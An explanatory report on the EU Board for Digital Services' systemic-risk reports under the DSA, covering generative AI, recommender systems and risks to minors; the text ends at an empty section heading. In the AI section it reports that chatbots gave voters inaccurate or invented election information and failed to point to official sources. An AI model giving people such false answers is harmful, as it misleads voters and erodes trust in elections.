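# The European Board for Digital Services' annual report on systemic risks

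## What the law requires and how the reports are made

The annual report on systemic risks surveys the dangers that the largest online platforms and search engines pose to people and public life in the European Union. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's regulation on online intermediaries, requires the European Board for Digital Services to publish the report together with the European Commission. The first edition appeared on 18 November 2025 and the second on 1 July 2026. Both describe recurring risks across services such as TikTok, Amazon and Google Search, the features that raise or lower those risks, and the steps that companies take against them.

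The European Commission's web page *European Board for Digital Services* describes the Board as an independent advisory group that came into being on 17 February 2024. Its members are the Digital Services Coordinators, the national authorities that coordinate supervision of the DSA in each Member State. The Commission chairs the Board, convenes its meetings, prepares the agenda and provides administrative and analytical support. The Commission also investigates the largest platforms under the DSA, so it may have open cases against companies covered by the general survey it helps to write.

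### The duties that feed the report

Most of the source material for the reports comes from the companies. The legal duties apply only to providers of services that the Commission has designated as very large, meaning those with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population.

Under Article 34, in the adopted text as the Council of the European Union published it, each provider must "diligently identify, analyse and assess" the systemic risks that stem from the design or functioning of its service, or from the use people make of it. It must do this at least once a year, and again before it launches any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. It has to consider how severe and how probable each risk is. Article 34(1) sets four areas that every assessment must cover:

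- the spread of illegal content;
- negative effects on fundamental rights, including privacy, freedom of expression, non-discrimination, the rights of the child and consumer protection;
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health and minors, and serious harm to a person's physical or mental well-being.

In the last three areas the duty covers "actual or foreseeable" effects, so a provider must assess harm that could happen as well as harm that already has. Article 34(2) also requires it to assess how certain factors affect each risk. These include recommender systems (the automated systems that select and order what a user sees), content moderation, terms and conditions, advertising systems and the provider's handling of data. The provider must also consider deliberate manipulation of the service,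 and regional and linguistic differences.

Article 35(1) requires providers to adopt "reasonable, proportionate and effective" mitigation measures that fit the risks they have found, with particular attention to fundamental rights. It lists eleven kinds of measure as examples, including interface redesign, age verification and prominent markings on deepfakes (generated or manipulated images, audio or video that falsely appear to be real).

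Article 37 requires a provider to pay an independent organisation to audit its compliance at least once a year. The auditor's opinion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the opinion is anything other than "positive", the auditor recommends specific measures. The provider then has one month to adopt an audit implementation report that either sets out how it will follow the recommendations or justifies not following them.

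Article 42 requires the provider to send its risk assessment report, its mitigation measures, the audit report and the audit implementation report to the Commission and to the Digital Services Coordinator of the country where it is established. The provider must also publish them within three months of receiving the audit report. It may remove confidential material from the public version, but the regulators get the complete text.

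The first published reports varied in age, length and method. Albert (2024), in *DSA risk assessment reports*, found that 19 of the 25 designated services published reports between 22 November and 4 December 2024. Most of these reports covered September 2022 to August 2023 and were already more than a year old, though some providers released newer ones. TikTok and X redacted passages. Snapchat's report ran to over 200 pages and LinkedIn's to fewer than 40. Watolla (2026), in *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures*, found that Snapchat rated the severity of a risk on three levels, Pinterest on four and TikTok on five, while Google used no scale. The assessments therefore have no common scale on which they could be combined.

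### Article 35(2), clause by clause

The Board "shall publish comprehensive reports, once a year", in cooperation with the Commission. Article 35(2) then fixes what goes into them.

Point (a) requires the reports to both identify and assess the "most prominent and recurrent systemic risks", whether providers reported them or they came to light through other sources. The legislators singled out three such sources: the public advertising repositories under Article 39, the data that regulators and approved researchers can obtain under Article 40, and the reports under Article 42. The article does not define "prominent" or "recurrent".

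Point (b) calls for "best practices" for providers to mitigate the risks in point (a). This requires selecting some practices over others, since "best" implies a comparison.

A closing sentence requires the reports to present the risks "broken down by the Member States in which they occurred" and for the Union as a whole, "as applicable", which leaves the Board some room where a risk does not vary by country.

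Article 35(3) gives the Commission a separate power. In cooperation with the Digital Services Coordinators, it may issue guidelines on particular risks that present best practices and recommend measures. It must first hold a public consultation. One example is its 2024 guidelines on electoral processes, which the Berlin-based civil liberties network Liberties cites in its submission to the Board. The Board's yearly report is compulsory and covers systemic risks as a whole, but it makes no recommendations, so providers have to look to the guidelines to learn what the Commission expects of them.

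### Periods, sources and the call for contributions

The first edition covers 17 February 2024 to 16 February 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Board for Digital Services and European Commission released First report* (2025). The second covers 17 February 2025 to 16 February 2026. For providers' reports, the dates in the second edition refer to when the provider sent the document to the regulators, so the events described may be much older. The first edition came out nine months after its period ended. Many of the risk assessments that providers had published by then looked back to 2022 and 2023, so some of its evidence was probably more than two years old. The second edition came out four and a half months after its period ended.

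The second edition (European Board for Digital Services, 2026) lists 23 platforms and 2 search engines, Bing and Google Search. The platforms include social networks such as Instagram, TikTok and X, marketplaces such as Amazon, Shein and Temu, two app stores, four pornography sites, Google Maps and Wikipedia. The Board worked from the published versions of the services' risk assessment reports, although the Commission and the coordinator in each provider's home country hold the unredacted ones. Outsiders can therefore check the quotations easily, but this part of the evidence leaves out anything a provider has redacted.

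Around this core the Board used several other kinds of material:

- audit reports and audit implementation reports;
- advertising repositories, transparency reports on content moderation, and the DSA Transparency Database, which collects the reasons platforms give for their moderation decisions;
- twice-yearly reports from signatories of the Code of Conduct on Disinformation, which became part of the DSA framework on 1 July 2025;
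- studies that the Commission and the coordinators commissioned, and research by academics and civil society organisations (CSOs);
- input from national authorities, from trusted flaggers (organisations with official recognition for their skill in spotting illegal content) and from the out-of-court bodies that settle disputes between users and platforms.

Digital Policy Alert gives a shorter list of sources for the first edition, but the main ones are the same: risk assessments, audits, transparency data, studies and submissions from civil society. The Board includes risks that providers did not identify only if several independent experts from research institutions and civil society organisations corroborate them. It states no such condition for what providers report about themselves.

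CSOs contribute through a questionnaire. In the version for the first edition, which Liberties reproduced in its answers, the Board asked "what makes the risk prominent or recurrent" and left contributors to decide what would count. The 2026 version, reproduced in Women's Aid's *Submission to the European Commission*, gives examples of what to consider, namely a risk's scale, frequency, cross-border nature and impact on specific vulnerable groups. These are the nearest thing to a definition of Article 35(2)'s "prominent" and "recurrent", but the Board sets no threshold and does not indicate how to weigh one against another.

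Women's Aid, an Irish organisation that works against domestic abuse, for example, sent the Board an answer citing 519 reports of intimate image abuse that the Irish service Hotline.ie received in 2024. The figure gives some indication of how common such abuse is in Ireland, but without matching figures from elsewhere, nobody can tell whether Ireland has a bigger problem than its neighbours. The questionnaire asks contributors whether their evidence concerns one Member State, several or the entire Union, but their answers do not make national figures comparable.

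The Board changed its questions on mitigation between the two years. In the first call, it told contributors that its report "should indicate best practices" and asked for examples. Liberties answered that such practices were "exceedingly rare" but nominated two, both from X: the company's attempt to support some of its measures with empirical evidence, and a report format that follows the logic of the DSA. In 2026 the Board asked simply for examples of mitigation measures. It also asked which type of provider each measure suited, and whether companies already used it or it was only a proposal.

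### How to read a finding

The second edition's pages on illegal products are typical. The Board first reports that nearly all providers and CSOs identified the risk, particularly on marketplaces and social media. It then lists examples (toys made with hazardous materials, endangered animals, prescription drugs, weapons), mostly without saying who reported which. In a text box on risk factors, providers describe sellers who reappear under new identities. A second box quotes individual companies, with page references. Temu, for instance, concedes that some traders outside the EU may not know enough about European product safety law.

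The main text therefore merges the accounts of companies and their critics. "Providers and CSOs reported" could refer to a handful of organisations or to most of them. The report indicates a risk's prominence only roughly, using words like "all", "nearly all" and "some", which describe how many mentioned the risk rather than how often harm occurs. Such a count can also follow almost automatically from the law. The Board notes that every provider identified risks from illegal content, but Article 34(1) obliges every provider to assess those risks.

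The European Board for Digital Services states that the contents of the report's boxes are illustrative, that they do not evaluate any provider's approach, and that neither the choice of examples nor their order implies a ranking. Temu's presence in a box is therefore not evidence that it is worse than its competitors. Temu may only have described the problem in a quotable way. Most of what the Board reports about advertising risks appears in the boxes, while the main text generally covers interface design and ordinary user content.

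The Board also distinguishes a risk of harm from "harm actually occurring", and explains in the second edition that its chapter on risks deals with the former. The chapter "does not present an overview of risks that would have materialised". Watolla, who quotes the same phrase from the first edition, takes it to mean that the Board left out foreseeable dangers, but the surrounding passage in the second edition suggests otherwise. An entry in the report is thus a claim that something could happen through a service, and the reader needs other evidence to know how often it does.

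Both editions state that they do not judge whether providers comply with the DSA, and neither offers guidance on how to comply. Both also avoid calling any mitigation measure a best practice, or even a good one. In the second edition, the Board says that for now it is trying to map the approaches it observes, and that later editions will aim to identify best practices as experience with enforcement grows. Watolla doubts that a report with these limits fulfils Article 35(2).

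Some early accounts of the first edition missed the disclaimers and reported that the platforms' measures were effective, which the Board had not found. Agence Europe's *Commission identifies "massive risks" on online platforms* says the report concluded that the measures "are proving effective", and *First report of the Digital Services Council on systemic risks* (2025), by the Polish regulator UKE, announced "a set of effective measures". Scott's *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* (2025) was more accurate in saying that regulators were "merely recapping" what companies and outside groups had already said in public.

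### What changed in the second edition

| | First edition | Second edition |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 48 pages | at least 67 pages |
| Opening section on minors | no | yes, over three pages |
| Chapter on risks | about 25 pages, in the order of Article 34(1) | nearly 40 pages, in the same order |
| Chapter on mitigation | about 10 pages, in the order of Article 35(1) | about 13 pages, partly by type of service |

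The total for the first edition comes from Agence Europe, and the chapter lengths are estimates from the page references in Watolla's paper. Most of the added length is in the chapter describing risks, but its coverage of civic discourse, elections and public security looks narrower than before. According to Watolla, the first edition broadened this area to include disinformation during crises and disasters, and the treatment of public figures. The second edition's table of contents has no heading for either.

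The new section on minors comes before the account of sources and methods. In it, the Board ranks risks to minors "amongst the most prominent and recurrent" and notes that children's online safety is the first priority in its work plan for late 2025 to late 2026. Most of the report relays the observations of providers and CSOs, but in this section members of the Board also report that they themselves observed risks to minors throughout the Union during the period.

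The structure of the mitigation chapter changed most. Watolla found that the first edition's chapter followed the list in Article 35(1) point by point, except that it spread measures to protect children among the other headings. The second edition starts with measures relevant to all providers, such as content moderation, safety by design and tools that give users more control. It then covers social media, online marketplaces, pornographic platforms and search engines separately, so a marketplace can find the measures most relevant to its business in one place. The Board also includes measures that may be relevant to Google Maps and Wikipedia, which fit none of the four groups.

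## What the reports say about generative AI

The European Board for Digital Services treats generative AI (AI that produces text, images, audio or video) mainly as a risk factor that makes other harms easier to cause or harder to stop. The second edition has no chapter on it, but lists AI in 12 of the 15 text boxes on risk factors, including those on child sexual abuse material and intellectual property. The boxes on terrorist content, discrimination, and physical and mental well-being have no AI entry.

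This arrangement follows Article 34(1), which sorts risks by the kind of harm rather than by technology. A fake nude made from someone's photograph can be illegal content, gender-based violence, a breach of privacy and a danger to minors, and the second edition mentions such images under all four. Remarks on the risks of chatbots are also spread across several sections.

### Which AI systems the reports reach

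The reports cover generative AI mainly when a provider builds it into a designated service, as X did with its chatbot Grok, or when users post AI-generated material on such a service, whatever tool they used to make it.

None of the 25 services in the second edition is a stand-alone chatbot such as ChatGPT. A chatbot that the Commission designated after that edition's reporting period could appear in the third edition at the earliest. Until then, the developer of a separate image generator does not have to assess its risks under the DSA. A deepfake from that generator falls within the survey once somebody uploads it to Instagram, but the developer does not tell the Board how the tool works or how often people misuse it. A child may also confide in a stand-alone chatbot without ever using a designated service.

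The German federation of women's counselling centres, bff, told the Board that platforms' advertising systems can promote external apps that generate sexualised deepfakes. The Spanish foundation Maldita.es warns in *Disinformation and Emerging Risks*, an account of its submission for the second edition, that weak safeguards on undesignated platforms also affect designated ones, because disinformation campaigns often run on several platforms at once.

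### What the first edition found

Two of the first edition's findings on AI concern elections. According to Creatives Unite's *First DSA Report Points to Key Systemic Risks on Large Online Platforms* (2025), the Board reported that AI-generated content may mimic authoritative sources of information, and that chatbots gave wrong election dates. While the first finding involves people using AI to deceive others, the chatbot errors come from the product itself and may involve no intent to harm, so removing posts or banning accounts would not help.

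Creatives Unite does not make clear whether either finding came from providers or CSOs. The European Fact-Checking Standards Network's *Platforms recognize that disinformation is a big systemic risk* (2025) reproduces the wider passages. In them, both providers and CSOs report false information about election dates, candidates' eligibility and voter registration. Several providers, alongside CSOs, also report misleading synthetic media about public figures. Both groups recognised the general problem, but no provider in these passages admits that its own chatbot gave a wrong date.

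Both findings about children came from civil society organisations. They warned that people can use generative AI to make sexual abuse material from any image of a child. They also reported that chatbots can foster emotional dependence in minors and may disrupt their development. Among providers, Google came closest to the first finding when it warned about image-based abuse that is often AI-generated, though Creatives Unite lists that warning under gender-based violence.

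Eurochild, a children's rights network, counts the treatment of AI among the successes of its own submission. It quotes the first edition as describing AI-made harmful material as "an increasing trend", and links this to grooming, sexual extortion and emotional manipulation by chatbots and AI companions. The quoted sentence includes no figure, so it doesn't show how large the problem is.

### What the second edition added

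The second edition covers more uses of AI and usually indicates who reported each one.

| Risk area | How generative AI makes it worse | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal products | Realistic fake reviews at scale | Marketplace providers |
| Sexual abuse material | Synthetic abuse images; guidance for grooming and sextortion | Providers and CSOs |
| Hate speech | Hateful images, video and audio, particularly in coded language | Social media providers |
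| Intellectual property | Unauthorised reproduction of existing works | Providers |
| Consumer protection | Deepfakes of public figures endorsing financial scams | CSOs |
| Privacy | Apps that undress people in photographs | CSOs |
| Elections | False answers from chatbots; impersonation of public figures and ordinary people | CSOs |
| Public security | Fake content meant to stoke violence | Providers and CSOs |
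| Gender-based violence | Non-consensual sexual images that are easier to make and harder to detect | Providers, CSOs and researchers |
| Public health | False health information and unproven treatments | Researchers |

Providers mostly describe what other people do with AI, such as writing fake reviews or copying protected works. Nearly all the comments on platforms' own AI tools come from civil society organisations, researchers or the Board. Save the Children Denmark, for instance, pointed out that platforms now embed image-manipulation tools by default, so children come across them without looking for them. Researchers warned that AI features built into platforms may misinterpret health information.

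Watolla noticed a similar tendency in X's 2024 risk assessment, which attributes harm on the platform largely to "bad actors" and to risks that begin offline. She objects that this shifts responsibility away from the provider. The objection is stronger for embedded AI, because the provider chose to add the tool and can change or remove it.

The Board also calls AI-generated summaries "particularly relevant" to civic discourse, elections and public security. It does not explain what can go wrong with them, who raised the concern or which services it has in mind. Search engines are an obvious candidate, since a user who reads a wrong summary may never open the page it came from.

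The report is much firmer on sexual deepfakes. Its opening section on minors states that AI-generated sexual deepfakes, mostly of women and minors, "have been widely disseminated" on some designated services. This is unusual because the report mostly describes what could happen, but the Board names no service and gives no numbers.

The second edition is vaguer than the first about emotional dependence on chatbots, and does not say that children might develop it. The Board writes only that "concerns have also arisen" about chatbots' possible effects on minors' mental well-being. The later section on well-being mentions generative AI once, citing a warning from civil society organisations that embedded tools may reinforce unrealistic beauty standards.

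### From a submission to a sentence in the report

Democracy Reporting International (DRI), a civil society organisation that specialises in elections, submitted evidence for the second edition. It reported that several chatbots had given inaccurate, misleading or invented information about candidates, parties, electoral procedures and eligibility to vote. None consistently sent users to official sources such as the websites of electoral authorities. The errors came up when users asked basic questions, so DRI concluded that the risk was "embedded in routine platform functionality".

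The Board quotes this passage in a box. It writes in its own summary on the previous page that some CSOs observed that chatbots "may disseminate mis- and disinformation" and may be manipulated. DRI observed actual errors, but the summary presents them as a possibility. The summary also leaves out ordinary use, the most important part of the finding, and mentions manipulation instead. The point about manipulation may have come from another organisation, but someone who reads only the summary could think that chatbots mislead voters mainly when someone tampers with them.

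Neither passage gives the chatbots' names, the number of questions, the languages or the share of wrong answers. The Board's sentence would be true of a chatbot that got one electoral question in 200 wrong, or one in three. It is also unclear from the wording whether DRI tested stand-alone chatbots, which the DSA's risk rules did not cover at the time, or only those built into designated platforms.

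Democracy Reporting International (DRI) does give figures in its report under the Code of Conduct on Disinformation for the first half of 2025. It counted 606 inauthentic TikTok accounts in Germany, Romania and Poland, and recorded that TikTok acted to remove 414 of them. The report also covers DRI's monitoring of six major chatbots, which may be part of the work behind the submission.

The Board softened a finding from tests of chatbots but passed on a claim about growth from Maldita.es almost unchanged. It quotes Maldita.es's claim that the risk from AI-generated disinformation "has increased exponentially", and writes in its own summary that some CSOs note an "exponential increase" in realistic fake content. It gives no data for either statement. The lack of figures in the second edition makes both the chatbot finding and the growth claim hard to judge, but the growth claim needs them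 more because "exponential" describes a rate.

### AI as a moderator

Providers also use AI to find and remove content. According to Scott, the Board concluded in the first edition that AI in content moderation "may both represent a risk factor and a mitigation measure".

Moderation software commonly scores how likely a post is to break a rule, and the provider removes or flags posts that score above a certain threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more illegal material but also removes more lawful speech. According to Creatives Unite's summary of the first edition, providers reported systems that recognise emojis used as code for selling drugs, but acknowledged trouble with subtle discrimination and local dialects.

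In the second edition, providers and civil society organisations (CSOs) report that automated systems remove lawful posts because they misread context and cultural references. Some CSOs also found that AI-generated content and visual propaganda may go undetected in minority languages spoken by diaspora communities in the EU.

Some providers pass difficult cases to trained staff and use their decisions to retrain the software. Human review helps, but the Board notes elsewhere that moderators make mistakes and have personal, cultural and political biases, which retraining can pass on to the software. Some CSOs suggested comparing moderation results with "gold standard" data, meaning examples that people have carefully labelled. If providers published such tests for each language, outsiders could see where automation does more harm than good.

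Generative AI also weakens hash-matching, one of the most common tools against child sexual abuse material. The technique turns a known illegal image into a digital fingerprint and looks for the same fingerprint in new uploads. A newly generated image has no fingerprint in the database until somebody finds it and adds it, so providers also need software that can recognise abuse in images that aren't in the database.

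### What providers do about it

Chapter 4 of the second edition contains several measures aimed at AI. Most come from providers:

- refusing prohibited requests when a user types them into a chatbot;
- red teaming, in which testers attack an AI system to find its weaknesses;
- banning the use of generative AI to show real people without their permission;
- labels and watermarks on AI-generated content, and metadata under the C2PA standard that records where a file came from and whether AI made or edited it;
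- safeguards that keep illegal material out of the data used to train AI systems;
- on search engines, an easier way to request the removal of sexualised deepfakes from results, and limits that stop visual search from matching private individuals' faces.

The first two measures apply before the AI has produced anything for the public. They suggest that some providers regard their own tools as risky, though the Board's chapter on risks mostly leaves it to others to make that point. Most of the remaining measures deal with images that already exist. If someone's photograph has been turned into a fake nude, removing the image from search results reduces its audience but leaves it online.

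Maldita.es explains that a user can download a labelled video from one platform and post it on another, where the warning disappears. Chapter 4 does not mention this weakness of labels. Metadata could help, but only if it stays with the file and the second platform reads it.

Some providers have also started "celeb bait protection", which famous people can join to keep their likenesses out of AI-generated content on the service. This may help against fake endorsements in scams, but it does little for the schoolchildren and other private individuals whom undressing tools also target. The Board records no equivalent scheme for them.

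Chapter 4 describes no measure against emotional dependence on chatbots. It mentions search engines that prioritise official information for election-related searches, and an in-app page with reliable information about voting. It mentions no measure that makes chatbots refer voters to the electoral authorities, which DRI found missing. The second edition omits some measures from the first to save space, and the Board asks readers to treat its lists as cumulative, so a measure's absence from the second edition does not prove that no provider has adopted it. The Board also cautions that companies may adopt a measure because it is cheap or easy, whether or not it works.

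### Enforcement over AI tools

The Grok case is the clearest test of the rules on embedded AI. On 26 January 2026 the Commission opened formal proceedings against X over the chatbot's deployment on the platform. It set out to examine whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks, including the spread of manipulated sexually explicit images, some of which might amount to child sexual abuse material. It would also examine whether X had carried out the extra risk assessment required before such a launch.

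The proceedings began three weeks before the second edition's reporting period ended, but the European Board for Digital Services does not mention Grok in that edition and quotes X only on terrorism, hate speech and elections. The Board may have been cautious about an open case, since it states that its report does not prejudge any investigation. Its strongest statement about AI, on the wide spread of sexual deepfakes, therefore leaves out the most prominent example.

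The Commission adopted its first non-compliance decision under the risk assessment rules on 28 May 2026, against Temu, over illegal products. As of that date, it had not found any provider in breach of those rules over an AI tool. But it found that Temu had failed to assess its risks diligently, so a poor assessment can itself be a breach. A provider that adds an image generator to its platform without first examining how people might abuse it could face the same finding.

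## What the reports say about recommender systems and minors

Recommender systems affect how many people see harmful material, which generative AI makes easier to produce. The second edition lists recommender systems in 8 of its 15 text boxes on risk factors. Those boxes cover hate speech, discrimination, elections, public security, gender-based violence, public health, minors, and physical and mental well-being.

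### How a feed spreads harm

The European Board for Digital Services does not set out the mechanism in one place, but its remarks on different risks fit together in four steps:

1. A provider that earns more when people stay longer has a reason to tune its recommender system to clicks, comments and viewing time.
2. Posts that provoke strong reactions get more engagement, so the system shows them to more people. The counselling federation bff told the Board that this can help misogynistic posts and image-based abuse to spread quickly.
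3. The system can promote a post before anyone flags it. During an attack or a disaster, a false report may already have a large audience by the time a moderator sees it.
4. The system learns from what each person looks at and offers more of the same. Zalando, the online fashion shop, describes a "feedback loop" that can expose customers repeatedly to the same beauty standards.

Repeated exposure is especially hard to moderate because no single post has to break a rule. TikTok uses the term "Concentrated Content" for material that may be fine to see occasionally but may be a problem for someone who sees it repeatedly. For example, fifty dieting videos in a row could harm a teenager even if one might not. According to Creatives Unite, the first edition also warned about cumulative exposure to legal but harmful content, especially for young users.

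Compulsive use is a different problem because it can occur even if every post is harmless. A child who watches football clips until two in the morning still loses sleep. The second edition links such use partly to recommender systems and partly to endless feeds, videos that play automatically, disruptive notifications, and likes that act as "social rewards". Some CSOs noted that features that are harmless on their own can become harmful in combination. Removing harmful posts would therefore not solve the problem, and a chronological feed might not help much either if it is still endless.

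Shein, an online marketplace, acknowledges that features such as unlimited scrolling could lead customers to spend money compulsively. Providers and civil society organisations also mention marketplaces' games and time-limited offers. The Board usually calls such behaviour "addiction-like", which is not a medical diagnosis. XVideos, a pornography site, points out that researchers have declined to classify compulsive pornography use as an addiction.

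### What providers concede and what CSOs allege

In six of the eight boxes, the Board indicates who raised the concern about recommender systems.

| Risk area | Providers | CSOs |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | The systems may expose users to hateful content | Systems tuned to engagement might amplify it |
| Discrimination | No comment recorded | The systems may amplify discriminatory content or disadvantage certain groups |
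| Elections | No comment recorded | Limits on the visibility of political content may harm public debate |
| Gender-based violence | Engagement-driven systems may inadvertently amplify abuse | Algorithms amplify misogynistic content and help people profit from it |
| Public health | The systems may promote unrealistic body images and help false health claims go viral | The systems may help false health claims go viral |
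| Minors | Tuning for engagement may lead to compulsive use and repeated exposure to borderline content | The same |

In the boxes on public security and well-being, the Board does not attribute its claims to anyone. This matters most for public security, where the Board says harmful posts can spread before anyone detects them. It does not indicate whether a provider admitted this, a CSO alleged it or the Board concluded it itself.

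Providers are most open about gender-based violence. They acknowledge that a system which puts interaction ahead of safety can make abuse more visible and even normalise it. But in the quoted extracts, Zalando and the pornography site XNXX describe the mechanism most frankly. None of the extracts from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat or X describes ranking by engagement as a source of harm. TikTok mentions "extended use" by younger users, but adds that the effects could depend on the individual's circumstances or choices. The Board chose the extracts only as illustrations, so these companies may say more elsewhere in their risk assessments.

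In the first edition, too, companies and civil society groups both worried that recommender systems could promote harmful or illegal content to increase engagement. Scott reports that they singled out content associated with gender-based violence. Creatives Unite reports that both groups described algorithms amplifying misleading content in elections. It also lists discrimination as a risk. LinkedIn, for instance, identified a risk that a biased system could affect which job candidates it suggests.

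### When too few people see a post

By contrast, some civil society organisations told the Board that restricting the visibility of political content can harm civic discourse, because freedom of expression includes being able to be seen as well as to post. Creatives Unite reports a similar concern from the first edition, that recommender systems may exclude certain groups' content or show it to too few people.

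Addressing one of the two complaints can make the other worse. A provider that shows less political content to make its feed calmer may also hide a small party or campaign group from people who want to hear from it. The party or group may never find out, because its posts are still online. The Board asks providers to take particular care with lawful political speech, but does not explain how to balance reach against amplification.

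One way to ease the conflict is to let users decide what they see, though this only helps those who find and use the tools for it. In the second edition, some providers and CSOs report tools for requesting more or less of a certain kind of content. Some CSOs also want users to be able to reset what the system has learned about them or switch to a chronological feed.

### Why outsiders cannot check the claims

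Providers publish very little about how their recommender systems behave. *From First to Second Iteration* (2026), by Liberties and the European Partnership for Democracy, examines risk assessments that became public in late 2025 for seven services (Facebook, Instagram, Google Search, YouTube, LinkedIn, TikTok and X). It concludes that recommender systems remain "the least assessable structural component of systemic risk".

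They scored the reports from "very weak" to "very strong" on four questions: whether the provider examines its own design, how broadly it understands civic discourse, whether outsiders can check that its measures work, and how open it is about its teams and consultations. Meta's reports for Facebook and Instagram scored "very weak" on whether outsiders can check the measures, and those of Google and LinkedIn scored "weak". TikTok described its recommender system more clearly and acknowledged the risk of rapid amplification, but disclosed no negative findings.

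The scores are the organisations' own judgement, but they reflect specific gaps in the data. To tell whether a change to a feed worked, an outsider would need to know how widely harmful posts spread before and after it. Liberties and EPD found no baseline for that comparison, no amplification rates for civic content and no measure of the variety of posts users see. Their study covers elections and civic discourse rather than children, although they also criticise Meta for not meaningfully addressing the concentration of young people on Instagram.

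Civil society groups had raised the same problem a year earlier. Euronews (2025) quotes a report in which the coalition CSCG found that many of the first risk assessments focused on content moderation instead of platform design.

The second edition reports a proposal from some CSOs that providers publish the results of A/B tests on features linked to systemic risks. In an A/B test, a company gives two groups of users different versions of a feature and compares what they do. For example, if a platform had tested a feed without autoplay on teenagers, the results would show how much less they watched. This would be much better evidence on compulsive use than anything the reports now contain.

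### The risks to minors

Much of the second edition's section on minors concerns contact with other people. Providers and CSOs report grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust to abuse them, and sextortion, in which someone threatens to publish intimate images unless the victim pays or sends more. Direct messages and anonymous profiles make both easier. CSOs add that platforms may recommend adult strangers to children as friends, so recommender systems can expose children to abusers as well as to harmful videos.

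Offenders also move between services, so a single platform may detect only part of the abuse. Facebook reports that offenders use coded keywords, take conversations elsewhere and return with new accounts after being blocked. According to Creatives Unite's summary, the first edition described adults posing as minors, and children ending up in less moderated spaces.

Cyberbullying can come from classmates as well as predators. Some providers told the Board that complicated reporting tools may discourage children from asking for help. Eurochild (2025) said in its submission for the first edition that children rarely report anything, because they do not trust the tools to work and the language is not suited to their age. If so, a low number of reports from children is poor evidence that a platform is safe.

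Self-harm content includes posts that encourage suicide or eating disorders. Instagram's category for it also covers instructions for extreme weight loss and posts that mock survivors. Providers and CSOs warn that such content can do more damage when children see it repeatedly. The second edition's annex lists an Amnesty International publication from October 2025 whose title says that TikTok is "still steering" vulnerable young people in France towards depressive and suicidal content. The Board reports none of that publication's results in the section on minors, though such research could help show whether recommender systems amplify this content.

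Several companies acknowledge that children can easily get past the barriers to pornography. AliExpress calls account creation the most critical point, because minors may lie about their age. Minors may also use an adult's account that someone has sold or passed on to them. Of the risks to minors that Google reviewed, it gave the highest inherent rating (the rating before any countermeasures) to children under the minimum age using its services and meeting harmful content.

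The Board also names "unsafe account settings" among the most prominent risks to minors but never explains the term. The measures that providers report suggest that the term covers public profiles, visible friend lists and precise location sharing.

Eurochild reports that the first edition covered the commercial exploitation of child influencers. In the second, CSOs warn that some platforms' payment policies give parents a financial reason to publish images and videos of their children, and that children in the audience may mistake an influencer's paid message for a friend's advice. The second edition attributes both concerns only to CSOs.

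The section on minors contains little evidence of how much harm occurs. The closest is an extract from the Knight-Georgetown Institute that links problematic social media use with anxiety, depression, poor body image and disordered eating. The extract does not establish whether such use causes these problems or results from them. The Board also cites a 2025 Eurobarometer survey, but it measures public concern rather than harm. In that survey, 93% of respondents wanted action on social media's effects on minors' mental health.

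### What became of Eurochild's evidence

The submission from Eurochild, which has 224 members in 42 countries, drew partly on conversations with children. In 2023 and 2024 its VOICE project consulted almost 500 children and more than 6,000 caregivers in 15 countries, ten of them in the EU. The children named isolation, anxiety and addiction as major risks. They did not always use the word addiction, but they recognised that they struggled to spend less time online.

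Eurochild attributed this difficulty to personalised feeds and features such as infinite scroll, citing "substantial evidence" that it did not identify at that point. The children's accounts support the claim that they struggle to stop, but do not prove which feature is responsible. Eurochild also could not compare countries in depth, so its submission contributed little to the breakdown by Member State that Article 35(2) calls for.

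In the first edition, the Board listed infinite scroll, autoplay, beauty filters and dark patterns (designs that manipulate people into choices they might not otherwise make). Eurochild quotes the sentence that follows: "several CSOs mentioned that such features and designs may be highly addictive". That sentence doesn't mention the consultation or the children, so a reader cannot tell whether the CSOs had asked hundreds of children or were giving their own opinion.

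It is also hard to tell how much influence Eurochild had, because Watolla found that the first edition generally does not link its claims to particular sources. For example, Eurochild asked regulators to distinguish between recommending something once and showing it to a child repeatedly. The first edition warned about cumulative exposure, but the idea may equally have come from another organisation or a provider.

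Eurochild's most useful request was that providers publish data on how many people use parental tools, how many reports they receive for each age group and type of content, and how often they recommend age-restricted content to children. It also asked for more attention to children with disabilities and those growing up outside family care. Eurochild's own list of what the Board took up includes none of these points. The list consists mainly of risks and protective measures, which the Board could add without new figures from the companies.

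### Measures to protect children

The second edition reports a wide range of measures relevant to children:

- **Age checks:** minimum ages, the removal of underage accounts, and age assurance on pornographic platforms. Some marketplaces require a credit card, which in some Member States only adults can hold, while others use a pop-up window that asks users to confirm they are over 18.
- **Default settings:** autoplay and precise location sharing switched off, private friends lists, and special accounts for teenagers aged 13 to 17. Some providers allow public profiles only from the age of 16.
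- **Limits on contact:** messages only between people who have accepted each other as friends or have each other's contact details, and controls on who can follow a minor.
- **Limits on use:** reminders and time-management tools from providers, and proposals from CSOs for daily limits that children cannot get around.
- **Parental controls:** screen-time limits, content restrictions and approval of app downloads.

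Some providers have also raised the minimum age for livestreaming from 13 to 16. Eurochild lists similar measures from the first edition, including limits on contact between minors and adults, high privacy settings by default and algorithms that favour age-appropriate content.

The second edition gives no evidence that any of these measures reduces harm. The Board even uses screen-time tools to illustrate that providers may adopt a measure that isn't effective. There is good reason to doubt some of the others too. A pop-up window relies on children being honest, but AliExpress says they may lie about their age when they open an account. Eurochild points out that parental controls do little for children whose parents cannot supervise them.

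Eurochild also objects that reminders to take a break make users responsible for managing a problem that the design causes. Default settings are more promising in this respect because they protect children who never open the settings menu. But they only work if the provider knows which users are children, so they depend on age checks.

The Commission has been trying to improve those checks. Its guidelines of 14 July 2025 recommend measures under Article 28, which requires platforms accessible to minors to give them a high level of privacy, safety and security. The Commission has also given Member States an age-verification app. The European Board for Digital Services (2026) said in a press statement of 15 April 2026 that technical updates were bringing the app into line with the guidelines' requirements on accuracy, reliability, robustness and non-intrusiveness. The statement includes no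 error rates or test results.

### Enforcement over addictive design and pornography

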